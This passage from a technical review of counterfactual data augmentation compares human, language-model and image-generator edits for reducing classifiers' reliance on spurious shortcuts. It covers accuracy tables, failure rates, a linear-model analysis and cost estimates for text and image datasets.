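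Parity at a ratio of 1 means that an edit improved the classifier about as much as a new question did, so any ratio below 1 should help a little. The threshold of 0.6, where the budget buys 43% more questions, is probably just where the gain becomes large enough to distinguish from the variation between samples.

Edits also helped when originals were scarce. Khashabi and colleagues kept the number of originals at 1,000 and found that accuracy rose as they added up to three edits of each.

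Parity looks less secure in the full datasets, which are almost the same size. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Training questions | Ordinary BoolQ | Crowd-edited BoolQ | Expert-edited BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,427 ordinary | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| 9,727 in edited clusters | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Both | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

The classifier trained on the edited clusters scored 6.2 points higher on MultiRC but 7.5 points lower on ordinary BoolQ. Its accuracy was nearly 10 points higher on other questions that crowd workers had edited, but slightly lower on questions that experts had edited. Some of what it learned must therefore have been specific to how the crowd workers edited.

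The MultiRC gain is hard to reconcile with Joshi and He's finding that more of these edits lowered scores on MultiRC, although they measured F1 instead of accuracy. The test here also has only 260 questions, so a gap of 6.2 points is about 16 questions.

### The price of a new example

The case for editing BoolQ also depends on an assumed price. Khashabi and colleagues' edited dataset cost 20 cents per question. They did not know what a BoolQ question had cost, so they took 60 cents as typical for question writing, which makes the ratio of editing cost to writing cost 0.33. At that ratio, they estimate gains of about 10% on the expert edits and 5% on MultiRC. If a new question cost 30 cents, the ratio would be 0.67, just above the range in which they found a clear benefit.

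Even 30 cents may be too high for the writing itself, because BoolQ's questions came from Google searches and nobody had to pay a writer for them. Someone still had to find a suitable paragraph and answer each question, but an edited question needs an answer too. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail for datasets built from existing questions.

Film reviews are a more extreme case. IMDb reviewers give a star rating, which provides the label, so a new labelled review costs almost nothing, while an edited review costs at least 65 cents. A size-matched baseline therefore favours the edits in this task, because anyone who could afford 1,707 of them could instead have collected every labelled review on the site.

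Editing is worthwhile when the cost of an edit, as a fraction of the cost of a new example, is less than the number of new examples the edit is worth. For yes/no questions, an edit may be worth nearly one new example and cost a third as much. For NLI, RoBERTa learned no more from edited pairs than from ordinary ones, and in Joshi and He's test it learned less. The timings are no evidence that the edits were cheaper. The usual argument for editing, that it saves money, is therefore weakest for NLI, the task in which researchers have studied editing most.

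### Programs that reverse the sentiment

A program can edit text for almost nothing, but early programs did it poorly. Kaushik and colleagues compared four style-transfer programs with human editors. BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews when trained with the programs' edits, below the 80.0% it reached when trained on ordinary film reviews alone.

Six of the eight comparisons in which automatic edits beat ordinary reviews were on tweets, where the ordinary baseline was weakest. The newest program was not always the best. For BERT on Amazon reviews, edits from the 2017 program gave 78.4%, while edits from the 2020 program gave 71.3%.

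A failed edit wastes 65 cents and also harms the data. If the program leaves the sentiment unchanged but the researcher reverses the label, the same words of praise appear once as positive and once as negative. This removes the opinion as a clue to the label, in the same way that a good edit removes the word "horror".

Suppose half of the training set is original text and half is edited, and a share f of the edits change nothing relevant. These failed edits reduce the deciding words' association with the label to 1 − f of its original strength. If 40% of edits fail, 60% of the association remains.

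### Human and machine edits of abusive posts

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, measured how often this happens with language models. They studied two tasks, detecting sexism and detecting hate speech. Human editors had already made sexist posts non-sexist and had edited hate speech in both directions. Sen and colleagues produced matching edits with three models:

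- Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to make particular kinds of change, such as negation
- Flan-T5, an open model from Google with 0.8 billion parameters
- ChatGPT, in the version based on GPT-3.5

They then trained RoBERTa on sets of equal size. Edits made up half of each augmented set for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. They tested it on new domains using three other sexism datasets, four other hate speech datasets, and HateCheck, a collection of test sentences written to expose weaknesses.

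Human edits gave the best average F1 across these tests for hate speech, while a mixture of human and machine edits did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits scored slightly lower but still beat ordinary data in both tasks. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. Human edits lowered scores in the original domain, as they had for reviews and NLI.

These gains are measured against a size-matched baseline, so they are some of the better evidence for human edits. Sen and colleagues also report that the main differences are statistically significant, except in one run on sexism. But with roughly 30,000 test posts for sexism and 70,000 for hate speech, even a very small difference would be statistically significant.

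They also measured how much a post's text helps the classifier predict the correct label, compared with a classifier that gets no text. A negative score means that the text misleads the classifier. On the new domains, the average score after training on original posts was −0.05 for sexism and −0.19 for hate speech. After training on originals with a mixture of human and machine edits, the averages were 0.10 and 0.17.

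### How the models' edits failed

Two members of the team labelled 100 edits from each model for each task, without seeing the originals. Overall, 57% of the machine edits for sexism and 70% for hate speech failed to change the label. ChatGPT failed on 14% for sexism and 42% for hate speech. The other two models must therefore have averaged failure rates of about 79% for sexism and 84% for hate speech.

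By the calculation above, a hate speech set that is half ChatGPT edits would keep 58% of the association between the deciding words and the label. A set that is half Polyjuice or Flan-T5 edits would keep about 16%. This fits Sen and colleagues' ranking, although a real classifier may be able to ignore some of the wrong labels.

Many of the failures came from changing too little. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is just as sexist. The table gives the average number of words or other tokens that each editor changed:

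| Editor | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 |

People changed about as many words as Flan-T5 when they edited sexist posts, but they chose the right ones. ChatGPT succeeded more often by rewriting much more of the post, so less of the context stayed fixed. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) tested several large language models on three tasks and found that they wrote fluently but also had trouble keeping their changes small.

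ChatGPT also sometimes refused to write hate speech. Sen and colleagues tried to filter out these refusals, but some entered the training data with the label "hate". Four of the five hate speech edits that were hardest for the classifier to learn were polite refusals.

Sen and colleagues print five of the edits that were easiest to learn. ChatGPT wrote all five, and all contain the word "filthy", which a classifier could use as a new shortcut to recognise such edits. The researchers also found that edits were easier to learn when they made a post hateful by adding the name of a group. Training on these edits could teach a classifier to treat harmless mentions of the group as hate.

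The comparison somewhat favors the human edits, because people had checked them and removed the bad ones. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked, since avoiding that work is a large part of the appeal of automation. Their result therefore shows that checked human edits beat unchecked ChatGPT edits. ChatGPT's edits might well have done as well as the human ones if someone had removed those with the wrong label, which made up 42% of its hate speech edits.

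ChatGPT could also do the task itself. Given instructions and a few examples, it often labeled text better than the RoBERTa classifiers did. It did much worse on a sexism dataset published after its release, so it may have seen the older test sets in training. If a language model really can do the task, the edits are useful only to someone who needs a smaller and cheaper classifier.

### Edits by open models in 2026

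In the more recent *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, three open models released in 2024 and 2025 edited pairs from XNLI, a version of MultiNLI translated into other languages. The researchers trained a multilingual BERT on up to 2,400 English pairs, with or without an English edit of each one. They tested it on ordinary pairs and on some of Kaushik and colleagues' human-edited pairs. The figures are percentages, and the flip rate is the share of edits that changed a classifier's prediction.

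| Source of edits | Flip rate | Ordinary XNLI | Human-edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 68.7 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4 | 69.9 | 26 |
| Gemma3-27B | 43.4 | 71.7 | 34 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 50.9 | 70.9 | 34 |

The edits raised accuracy on ordinary pairs by 1 to 3 points, although they also doubled the amount of data. On human-edited pairs, where edits should help most, accuracy fell from 38% to 26%, but this is weak evidence. Every score is an even number, which suggests a test of about 50 pairs, so the drop would be six pairs. The baseline was also close to the 33% expected from guessing.

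Topic classification gave the opposite result. On English texts that people had edited to change the topic, accuracy rose from 68% to between 82% and 86%, while accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. Changing a topic is probably easier for a language model than changing what a sentence implies.

Poor edits also hurt accuracy in languages the models knew less well. When the researchers trained on all six languages together, edits raised English accuracy on XNLI by 1.2 to 2.4 points but lowered Swahili accuracy by 1.3 to 3.8 points. All three models had a lower flip rate in Swahili than in English. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than these three and would probably make fewer such errors.

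### Which model judges the edits

A low failure rate means little if the method for judging the edits is unreliable. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* measures flip rates with a multilingual BERT classifier that gets 18% of English XNLI pairs wrong. This suits the paper's main aim of explaining that classifier's behaviour, but a change in its prediction does not show that the correct label has changed. In topic classification, 87% to 92% of English edits changed the prediction, yet the researchers report that edits in this task often left the correct topic unchanged.

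The flip rate was also a poor guide to which edits would help. Gemma had the lowest flip rate for English XNLI, but its edits gave the largest gain on ordinary pairs. The comparison is rough because training settings differed between the models, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Even for human edits, how often the labels are accepted depends on the judge. Treviso and colleagues' classifiers accepted the labels of the human-edited SNLI examples about 11 percentage points more often than Chen and colleagues' human annotators did.

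Filtering edits with a classifier that has learned a shortcut may also remove the edits that would correct it. For instance, a classifier trained on SNLI might still label pairs as contradictions after Román Jaimes had made their "nobody is" hypotheses true. The filter would then discard those pairs and keep the edits that fit the shortcut.

Simple filters can catch the crudest errors. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, the models returned the original text unchanged in 2.1% of cases on XNLI and 6.7% in topic classification, and sometimes answered in the wrong language. Removing both kinds of error from Qwen's XNLI edits raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points in English, Arabic, German and Spanish. The researchers did not remove edits that contradicted themselves or only added a "not", because finding them by hand takes too long.

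### From writing to checking

Sen and colleagues paid OpenAI $162.22 for about 40,600 edits and for labelling some 100,000 test posts. Each edit therefore cost at most about 0.4 cents, compared with the 65 cents that Kaushik and colleagues paid a person.

The saving shrinks once people check the results, because they must read the failed edits as well as the good ones. The table combines ChatGPT's failure rates with two prices for checking an edit. The lower is the price for three checkers implied by Kaushik and colleagues' total, and the higher is three payments of 15 cents. For simplicity, the table assumes that every human edit is usable.

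| Editor | Usable edits | Cost per usable edit, 10-cent check | Cost per usable edit, 45-cent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sexism | 86% | 12 cents | 53 cents |
| ChatGPT, hate speech | 58% | 18 cents | 78 cents |
| Person | 100% | 75 cents | $1.10 |

These prices come from a different task and would vary in practice. ChatGPT's hate speech edits cost about a quarter as much as human ones at the lower price and about 70% as much at the higher price. Writing the edits accounts for less than 1 cent of every ChatGPT figure, so a cheaper language model would save almost nothing unless its edits also failed less often.

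## Editing the object or editing its surroundings in images

A label-flipping edit might turn a landbird into a waterbird and keep the forest behind it, while a label-preserving edit might keep the bird and replace the forest with a lake. Both edits should stop a classifier from relying on the forest, but they fail in different ways when they are incomplete.

Suppose waterbirds differ from landbirds in their bills, feet and plumage, and a generator turns one into the other by redrawing only the bill. The same feet and plumage then appear under both labels, so a classifier trained on the original and edited images learns to ignore both features, as happens with incomplete text edits.

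Suppose the generator keeps the bird and replaces the scene, but leaves in place a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of landbirds. The bird's features still match its label, because the edit changed neither. The background no longer predicts the label, but the watermark still does, and the classifier may rely on it more.

### Partial scene edits in the linear model

Joshi and He analysed only edits that reverse the label. The calculation below extends their linear model to edits that keep the label and does not come from their paper.

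The object supplies the robust features and the scene supplies the spurious ones. Each group has a squared norm of 1, as before. Each edited copy keeps its object and label but reverses a share k of the scene features, as when a waterbird moves from water to land. In the combined data, the edited scene features have no correlation with the label, the object or the rest of the scene, so the least-squares fit gives them no weight. The remaining features have a combined squared norm of 2 − k, and the weight of each is its mean times

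1 / (3 − k)

This multiplier is 1/3 for ordinary data and 0.4 when the edits cover half the scene. It approaches 1/2, the object's weight in the robust model, as the edits come closer to covering all of it. But the weight on the unedited scene features grows at the same rate.

Let μᵤ be the means of the unedited scene features. The weights then differ from the robust model's by −μᵣ(1 − k)/(2(3 − k)) on the object and μᵤ/(3 − k) on the scene. In a new domain where the scene no longer predicts the label, this gives

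error = (1 − k) / (2(3 − k))

The error is 0.167 for ordinary data, 0.10 when the edits cover half of the scene, and 0 when they cover all of it. Because the error keeps falling as the edits cover more of the scene, scene edits have no break-even point, unlike label-flipping edits. The table compares accuracy in the new domain, where training on ordinary data gives 76%.

| Share edited | Object edits | Scene edits |
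|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69% | 78% |
| 50% | 76% | 79% |
| 80% | 81% | 82% |
| 100% | 84% | 84% |

These averages hide losses on some images. Suppose the edits cover half of the scene, and in some test images one or both halves mislead, meaning that they point to the wrong label as strongly as they pointed to the right one in training:

| Scene in the test images | Ordinary training | Half of the scene edited |
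|---|---|---|
| Both halves match the label | 92% | 89% |
| Only the edited half misleads | 76% | 89% |
| Only the unedited half misleads | 76% | 66% |
| Both halves mislead | 50% | 66% |

Accuracy falls by 10 points when only the unedited half of the image is misleading. With ordinary training, the half that matched the label partly compensated for the misleading half. After the edits, the classifier ignores the matching half and relies more on the misleading one.

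*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proved a similar result for features with two values, such as a watermark that agrees or disagrees with the label. Editing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group, but it can lower accuracy on other groups. In this model, a feature adds its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts them when it disagrees, where p is the fraction of training examples in which the feature agrees with the label.

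Suppose the object's features agree with the label 90% of the time (log odds of 2.2), and the background and watermark each agree 95% of the time (2.9). A landbird in a forest with a misleading watermark scores 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, which is positive, so the classifier gets it right. After edits remove the background's influence, the score falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the classifier gets it wrong.

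Editing some of the shortcuts can be enough. If the object's features agreed with the label 99% of the time (4.6), they would outweigh the watermark alone but not the watermark and background together, so only the background would need editing.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion using causal inference in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. They treat a label-preserving edit as an intervention on the input and show that, for linear models, the edit reduces bias from hidden common causes when it changes spurious features.

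### Removing one shortcut and leaving another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for testing whether removing one shortcut strengthens another. Each image shows a car on a background with a second object beside it, and the classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The backgrounds and second objects are also either urban, such as alleys and fire hydrants, or country, such as forest roads and cows. The background and the second object each match the car's category in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of each other, so both mismatch in only about 20.

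The table gives accuracy on the training mix, followed by the change in percentage points when the background, the second object or both are misleading. Group DRO, a training method from Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight to groups with high error and requires labels for the shortcut.

| Training | Training mix | Background misleads | Second object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
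| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Chang and colleagues' edits | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO with second-object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |

Group DRO with background labels reduced the drop in accuracy from a misleading background to 4.2 points, but more than doubled the drop from a misleading second object. With labels for the second object, the reverse happened. Accuracy still improved when the background and the second object were both misleading, as the linear model predicts for the worst case.

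The evidence from edits is much weaker here. Li and colleagues count Chang and colleagues' edits as another example of the effect, because the loss from a misleading background grew from 15.3 to 16.0 points. But the test set has 500 images, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Only about 125 of those have a misleading background and a matching second object, so the 0.7-point increase is about one image.

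Li and colleagues also found a new shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4% across all classes.

They then trained on edits of one factor at a time and tested on all three factors. The table gives changes in percentage points when the test pictures get a watermark, a new texture or a mismatched background. The carton column shows how much the watermark raises accuracy on cartons. In every column, a figure closer to zero means less reliance on the shortcut.

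| Training edits | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | New texture | Mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermark | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Texture | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |

Each edit reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted and had little effect on the others. The largest apparent side effect is the rise from 30 to 36 for cartons, but ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference is only three pictures. Li and colleagues retrained only the output layer in these tests, which may have reduced both the side effects and the benefits.

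Alavi's experiments are a better test because they changed each factor exactly. In one, Alavi pasted birds onto land or water, as in Waterbirds, and added a watermark that matched the label 90% of the time. Background edits reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark did not match the label. Watermark edits reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background did not match the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with no edits to 93.4% with background edits, 85.8% with watermark edits and 98.2% with both.

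The losses were larger when the object was harder to recognise. Alavi added artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a border, to small pictures of cats and dogs and trained a network from scratch. When the pictures had eight shortcuts, editing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four could mislead the network. Robustness to the edited shortcuts did not extend to the unedited ones.

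This is the image version of training on insertions and testing on negations, but the harm has a different cause. Insertion edits made a text classifier ignore evidence it needed, while scene edits leave that evidence alone and remove the shortcuts that had been masking the effect of another shortcut.

Li and colleagues address this by editing every known shortcut and training a separate output layer on each kind of edit. Another layer estimates which kind of change a test picture shows and weights the other layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method requires a list of the shortcuts and a way to edit each one.

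### When scene edits do harm

Scene edits stop being safe if they damage the object. Alavi calculated how many damaged copies a classifier can tolerate, counting a copy as damaged if it shows an object of the other class but keeps the old label. If the object's features agree with the label 99% of the time and the edits leave a watermark unedited that agrees 95% of the time, the limit is about 4% of the training images. Above that, the classifier misclassifies images with a misleading watermark. If the edits cover every shortcut, the limit rises to 50%.

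In the bird experiment, Alavi put the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the images used for background edits. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A small share of bad edits can therefore cancel the benefit if another shortcut is available.

Editing artefacts can also do harm when they are associated with one class. Suppose the editing program leaves a faint outline around each bird. If the edited copies include equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, the outline doesn't help predict the class. But if someone edits only landbirds, perhaps because pictures of landbirds over water are rare, the outline becomes a sign of a landbird. People editing text created a similar cue when they added "not" to produce contradictions.

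Scenes may also contain real information, and a classifier that ignores it loses accuracy. Alavi's cat and dog images are an extreme case. The ordinary network scored 99.2% on the training mix, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73%. If a shortcut will keep working where people use the classifier, removing it makes the classifier less accurate.

The remaining correlation also depends on how the editor chooses the new scene. The linear calculation assumes that each copy has the opposite scene, which cancels the correlation exactly. If the copies have random scenes instead, as in Roder and Schweighofer's method, adding one copy per original leaves half of the correlation. Alavi recommends editing every training image, so that no originals remain to contribute to the correlation.

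### Choosing edits without a list of shortcuts

A list of shortcuts is a weak starting point, as ImageNet's watermark shows. *MiMu* (2025) notes that pictures may contain shortcuts other than watermarks, backgrounds and textures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that a test built around known shortcuts cannot show whether a classifier relies on relevant features, because the classifier may have switched to an unknown shortcut.

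Some methods therefore start from the classifier. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). A program changes each training picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, which can be a person or another model, then compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the label has changed. If it has not, the edit has exposed a shortcut, and the researchers add the edited picture to the training set with its original label. They then retrain the classifier and can repeat the process.

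For example, a classifier trained to recognise smiles may change its answer when the program adds a copyright tag to the photo. The teacher sees the same expression in both pictures, so the edited copy keeps the original label. Most of the new training data therefore consists of label-preserving edits. In the paper's text, edits that do change the relevant feature are added with the new label, but the printed algorithm leaves them out.

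Bender and colleagues tested five tasks, each with a known shortcut:

- Square: the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut
- Smiling: facial expression, with a copyright tag
- Blond: hair colour, with gender
- Camelyon: cancer in tissue images, with the hospital that supplied them
- Follicles: the growth stage of follicles in rat ovaries, with their size

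The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged equally over the four combinations of label and shortcut. The method in the second row uses the same image generator as CFKD but edits images without regard to the classifier. RR-ClArC reduces a network's sensitivity to a labelled shortcut.

| Training | Square | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
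| Untargeted variations | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on four of the five tasks. Bender and colleagues say the comparison disadvantaged CFKD, because the other methods received perfect labels for the shortcut. But in most experiments CFKD's teacher was a network trained on additional data without the artificial shortcut, and someone who had such a network could use it as the classifier. A human teacher also improved the classifier on Square, which is better evidence that CFKD would work in realistic use, although Square is a very simple task.

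The researchers also tried a teacher that accepted edits at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. They take this as proof that the gains come from the teacher's knowledge and not from more pictures. The result does show that wrong labels are harmful, but the untargeted variations are a more relevant control. On three tasks, however, the scores with these variations are identical to those from ordinary training, which suggests that the procedure may have kept the original classifier.

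Results also depended heavily on the editing program. On Square, CFKD stayed at 51.1% with an older program called ACE but reached 94.5% with the newer SCE. On Camelyon, two older programs made the classifier worse.

### Separate edits of one picture

The smallest edit that changes a classifier's answer may change several features at once. For example, a program that makes a person's hair blond may also add make-up or change the person's apparent gender. A teacher then cannot tell which of these changes affected the classifier's answer.

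Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, try to separate these changes with a method called DiDAE. A pretrained image model, such as CLIP, represents each picture as a list of numbers, and DiDAE splits this representation into directions that ideally correspond to single features. It then shifts the representation along one direction at a time and uses an image generator to draw each result. One portrait can produce several edits, each meant to change only one feature.

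Combined with CFKD, DiDAE raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9% on Square and from 74.3% to 78.3% on Blond. The older combination of CFKD and SCE reached 94.5% and 79.1%, so DiDAE's several edits per picture did not outperform SCE's edits. DiDAE was much faster, however, producing about 64 edits per second on Square, while SCE produced about one every 50 seconds.

It also works with classifiers that add only an output layer to a frozen pretrained model. On Blond, it raised such a classifier's accuracy from 55.0% to 72.3%. Removing the gender direction from the model's representation, without making any pictures, gave 66.8%. Bender and Morik suggest that the model stores the same information in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others, while changing the picture affects them all.

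An extended version, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), provides the best example of a shortcut that nobody had listed. The researchers trained a classifier on ordinary ImageNet pictures to tell freight cars from passenger cars. They took 6,144 directions from an existing model and ranked them by how often an edit along each one changed the classifier's prediction. One high-ranking direction corresponded to a view straight down a railway track, which does not indicate the kind of car. Graffiti, which earlier researchers had reported as a shortcut for freight cars, also ranked highly.

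A person marked the track direction as spurious, and one round of retraining raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain is small because the classifier was already accurate, but retraining removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The person judged the whole direction at once, without having to check each picture.

Such methods can find an unlisted shortcut only if the classifier depends on it enough for an edit to change its prediction. The generator must also be able to draw the change, and the teacher must recognise it as irrelevant. The CFKD results on unlisted shortcuts are less convincing. The method still helped when the researchers put no artificial correlation in the training data. They attribute this gain to other, unknown shortcuts, but the teacher's extra training data could also explain it.

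### Hiding part of the object

A classifier may rely on one part of an object and neglect the rest. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a swan that a classifier recognises only by its head. The paper's method, SS-CA, divides each picture into regions and searches for a small set whose removal moves the classifier's prediction towards another class. It fills those regions with a mixture of blurred detail and average colour and keeps the original label. It discards the edited copy if the classifier no longer classifies it correctly.

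SS-CA does not fit neatly into either kind of edit because it keeps the label but often changes the object. It aims to make the classifier use more of the robust features, which addresses the narrowness that label-flipping edits can cause. It also risks making the classifier rely more on the scene. If the object's head is missing from many training copies, the classifier may give more weight to the neck and wings, or to the water. In the linear model, hiding some object features while keeping the label raises the weight on everything left visible, including the scene.

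The table shows accuracy before and after SS-CA for three networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-S contains sketches.

| Network | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.5 → 92.7 | 60.9 → 68.0 | 57.6 → 61.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.5 → 94.9 | 53.2 → 55.5 | 47.8 → 50.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 91.3 → 93.0 | 50.1 → 54.2 | 45.8 → 46.5 |

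Accuracy improved in every test, including on the original kind of picture, whereas most text edits had reduced accuracy on the original kind of text. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 31.6% to 49.7%, while ResNet-101 gained only 1.6 points. CLIP's baseline may have been poorly trained, because the researchers trained only its output layer and used a learning rate of one millionth, which is very low for that purpose.

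Most of CLIP's large gain came from the way SS-CA fills the hidden regions. Choosing the regions by their effect on the decision raised ImageNet-R accuracy to 34.8%, and the mixed filling raised it to 49.7%. The method increased training time by about half.

SS-CA doesn't need a list of shortcuts because it hides whatever region supports the classifier's decision. If the classifier uses a watermark, SS-CA can hide it. It is less suited to shortcuts spread across the whole picture, such as a colour tint. Artwork and sketches are an incomplete test of the scene risk because they change texture, style and background together.

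### Where images differ from text

Researchers could measure how narrow a text edit was by counting the words and phrases it changed, but counting changed pixels doesn't show how narrow an image edit is. A watermark changes few pixels but can determine a classifier's prediction, while a new background changes most of the image and may not affect a classifier that uses the object. Researchers need another model or a person to look at the edited image and identify which features changed.

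Intended changes are easier to check with a model than unintended ones. When Bender, Kunz and colleagues rank directions, they feed each edited picture back through the image model and count it only if the intended feature changed the right way, but other features may have changed too.

Image generators also make changes that nobody requested. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in such generators between making the requested change faithfully and preserving the identity of what the picture shows.

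The unrequested changes may also follow the shortcut. A generator trained on photos where blond hair goes with make-up may add make-up when asked for blond hair. The edited copy then has a new label and the shortcut feature that matches it. The same fault occurs in text when an editor changes the context by mistake.

Generators can also change too little. Alavi compared exact scene edits with edits from an image generator. For the exact edits, a language model chose from the benchmark's own ways of changing a scene. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

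| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 | 20.0 |
| Generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Exact edits | 93.5 | 94.1 |

At most 0.3% of the generated edits damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the background to the other type. The check was therefore good at protecting the label but did not reliably catch edits that failed to change the background as intended.

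A failed scene edit does less harm than a failed object edit because it only adds a near-duplicate image with the correct label. In the linear model, if 60% of scene edits leave the scene unchanged and the rest reverse it, the scene keeps 60% of its correlation with the label and the object keeps all of its correlation. If 60% of object edits fail but the images still receive the new label, the object keeps only 40% of its correlation and the scene keeps none.

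## Edited images against the same budget of ordinary images

Most image results so far compare training on edits with training on the original pictures alone. Huang and colleagues tested text edits more strictly, by comparing them with the same number of ordinary examples. Few image researchers have made this comparison, and many of those who did were testing pictures generated from captions, rather than edits that change part of a source picture. A picture generated from a caption has no partner that differs from it in one factor, so these results apply to edits only indirectly.

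### Edits compared with added photographs

*Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest image counterpart to Huang and colleagues' test. Its method, ALIA, edits images without changing their labels. A captioning program describes the training images, and GPT-4 condenses the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "standing on a rock". Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image generator, then redraws training images to fit each setting.

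Two filters remove failed edits. The first uses CLIP to discard pictures that no longer look like a bird or an animal. The second discards any edit that a classifier trained on the originals labels with high confidence. High confidence suggests that the edit changed too little if the label is correct, or damaged the object if the label is wrong.

Dunlap and colleagues added either edited images or the same number of real photographs to two datasets. CUB contains 200 bird species, and its test pictures resemble its training pictures. The other dataset is a seven-class subset of iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures, and its test pictures come from two new sites. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

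| Dataset | Original pictures | Pictures added | Originals only | With edits | With real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 6,052 | 2,224 | 67.5 | 84.9 | 74.1 |
| CUB | 4,994 | 1,000 | 69.2 | 72.2 | 73.8 |

On iWildCam, the edits beat the same number of real photographs by almost 11 points. GPT-4 derived the settings for the edits from empty pictures of the two test sites, while the added photographs came from other sites. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that this tailoring to the test sites explains part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because edits with the generic description "in the wild" still reached 79.9%.

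The photographs were also a weak baseline. CutMix, which pastes patches of training pictures into one another, reached 77.6% accuracy without new photographs. The extra sites may not have looked much like the test sites. Elephants and impalas make up about 77% of the test pictures, so another pair of sites could easily give a different result. The choice of editing program mattered too. When Dunlap and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix, which follows written instructions, accuracy was 76.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

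On CUB, real photographs raised accuracy by 4.6 points and edited images raised it by 3.0. RandAugment, which applies simple random transformations to the training images, did slightly better than the edits, at 72.9%. Adding more than 1,000 edits reduced accuracy.

On their code page, Dunlap and colleagues report a bug in how their program saved trained classifiers, and say that simple transformations now beat ALIA on CUB. The CUB figures above agree with that notice, so they have probably been corrected. It is less certain that the iWildCam figures have been corrected.

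Dunlap and colleagues also tested a small version of Waterbirds in which every training picture had a matching background. Adding 839 edited pictures brought accuracy to 71.4%, and adding 839 unedited pictures with mismatched backgrounds helped more. But Waterbirds pictures are composites, so these "real" additions were also birds pasted onto the opposite background. The result shows that exact composites of new birds helped more than a generator's edits of old ones, but it provides little evidence about photographs.

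ALIA's second filter may have been harmful on Waterbirds because, as with text, a filter that relies on the shortcut can discard the edits that would correct that reliance, such as a landbird over water. Filtering changed accuracy only from 70.2% to 71.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

### Fresh pictures compared with retrieved ones

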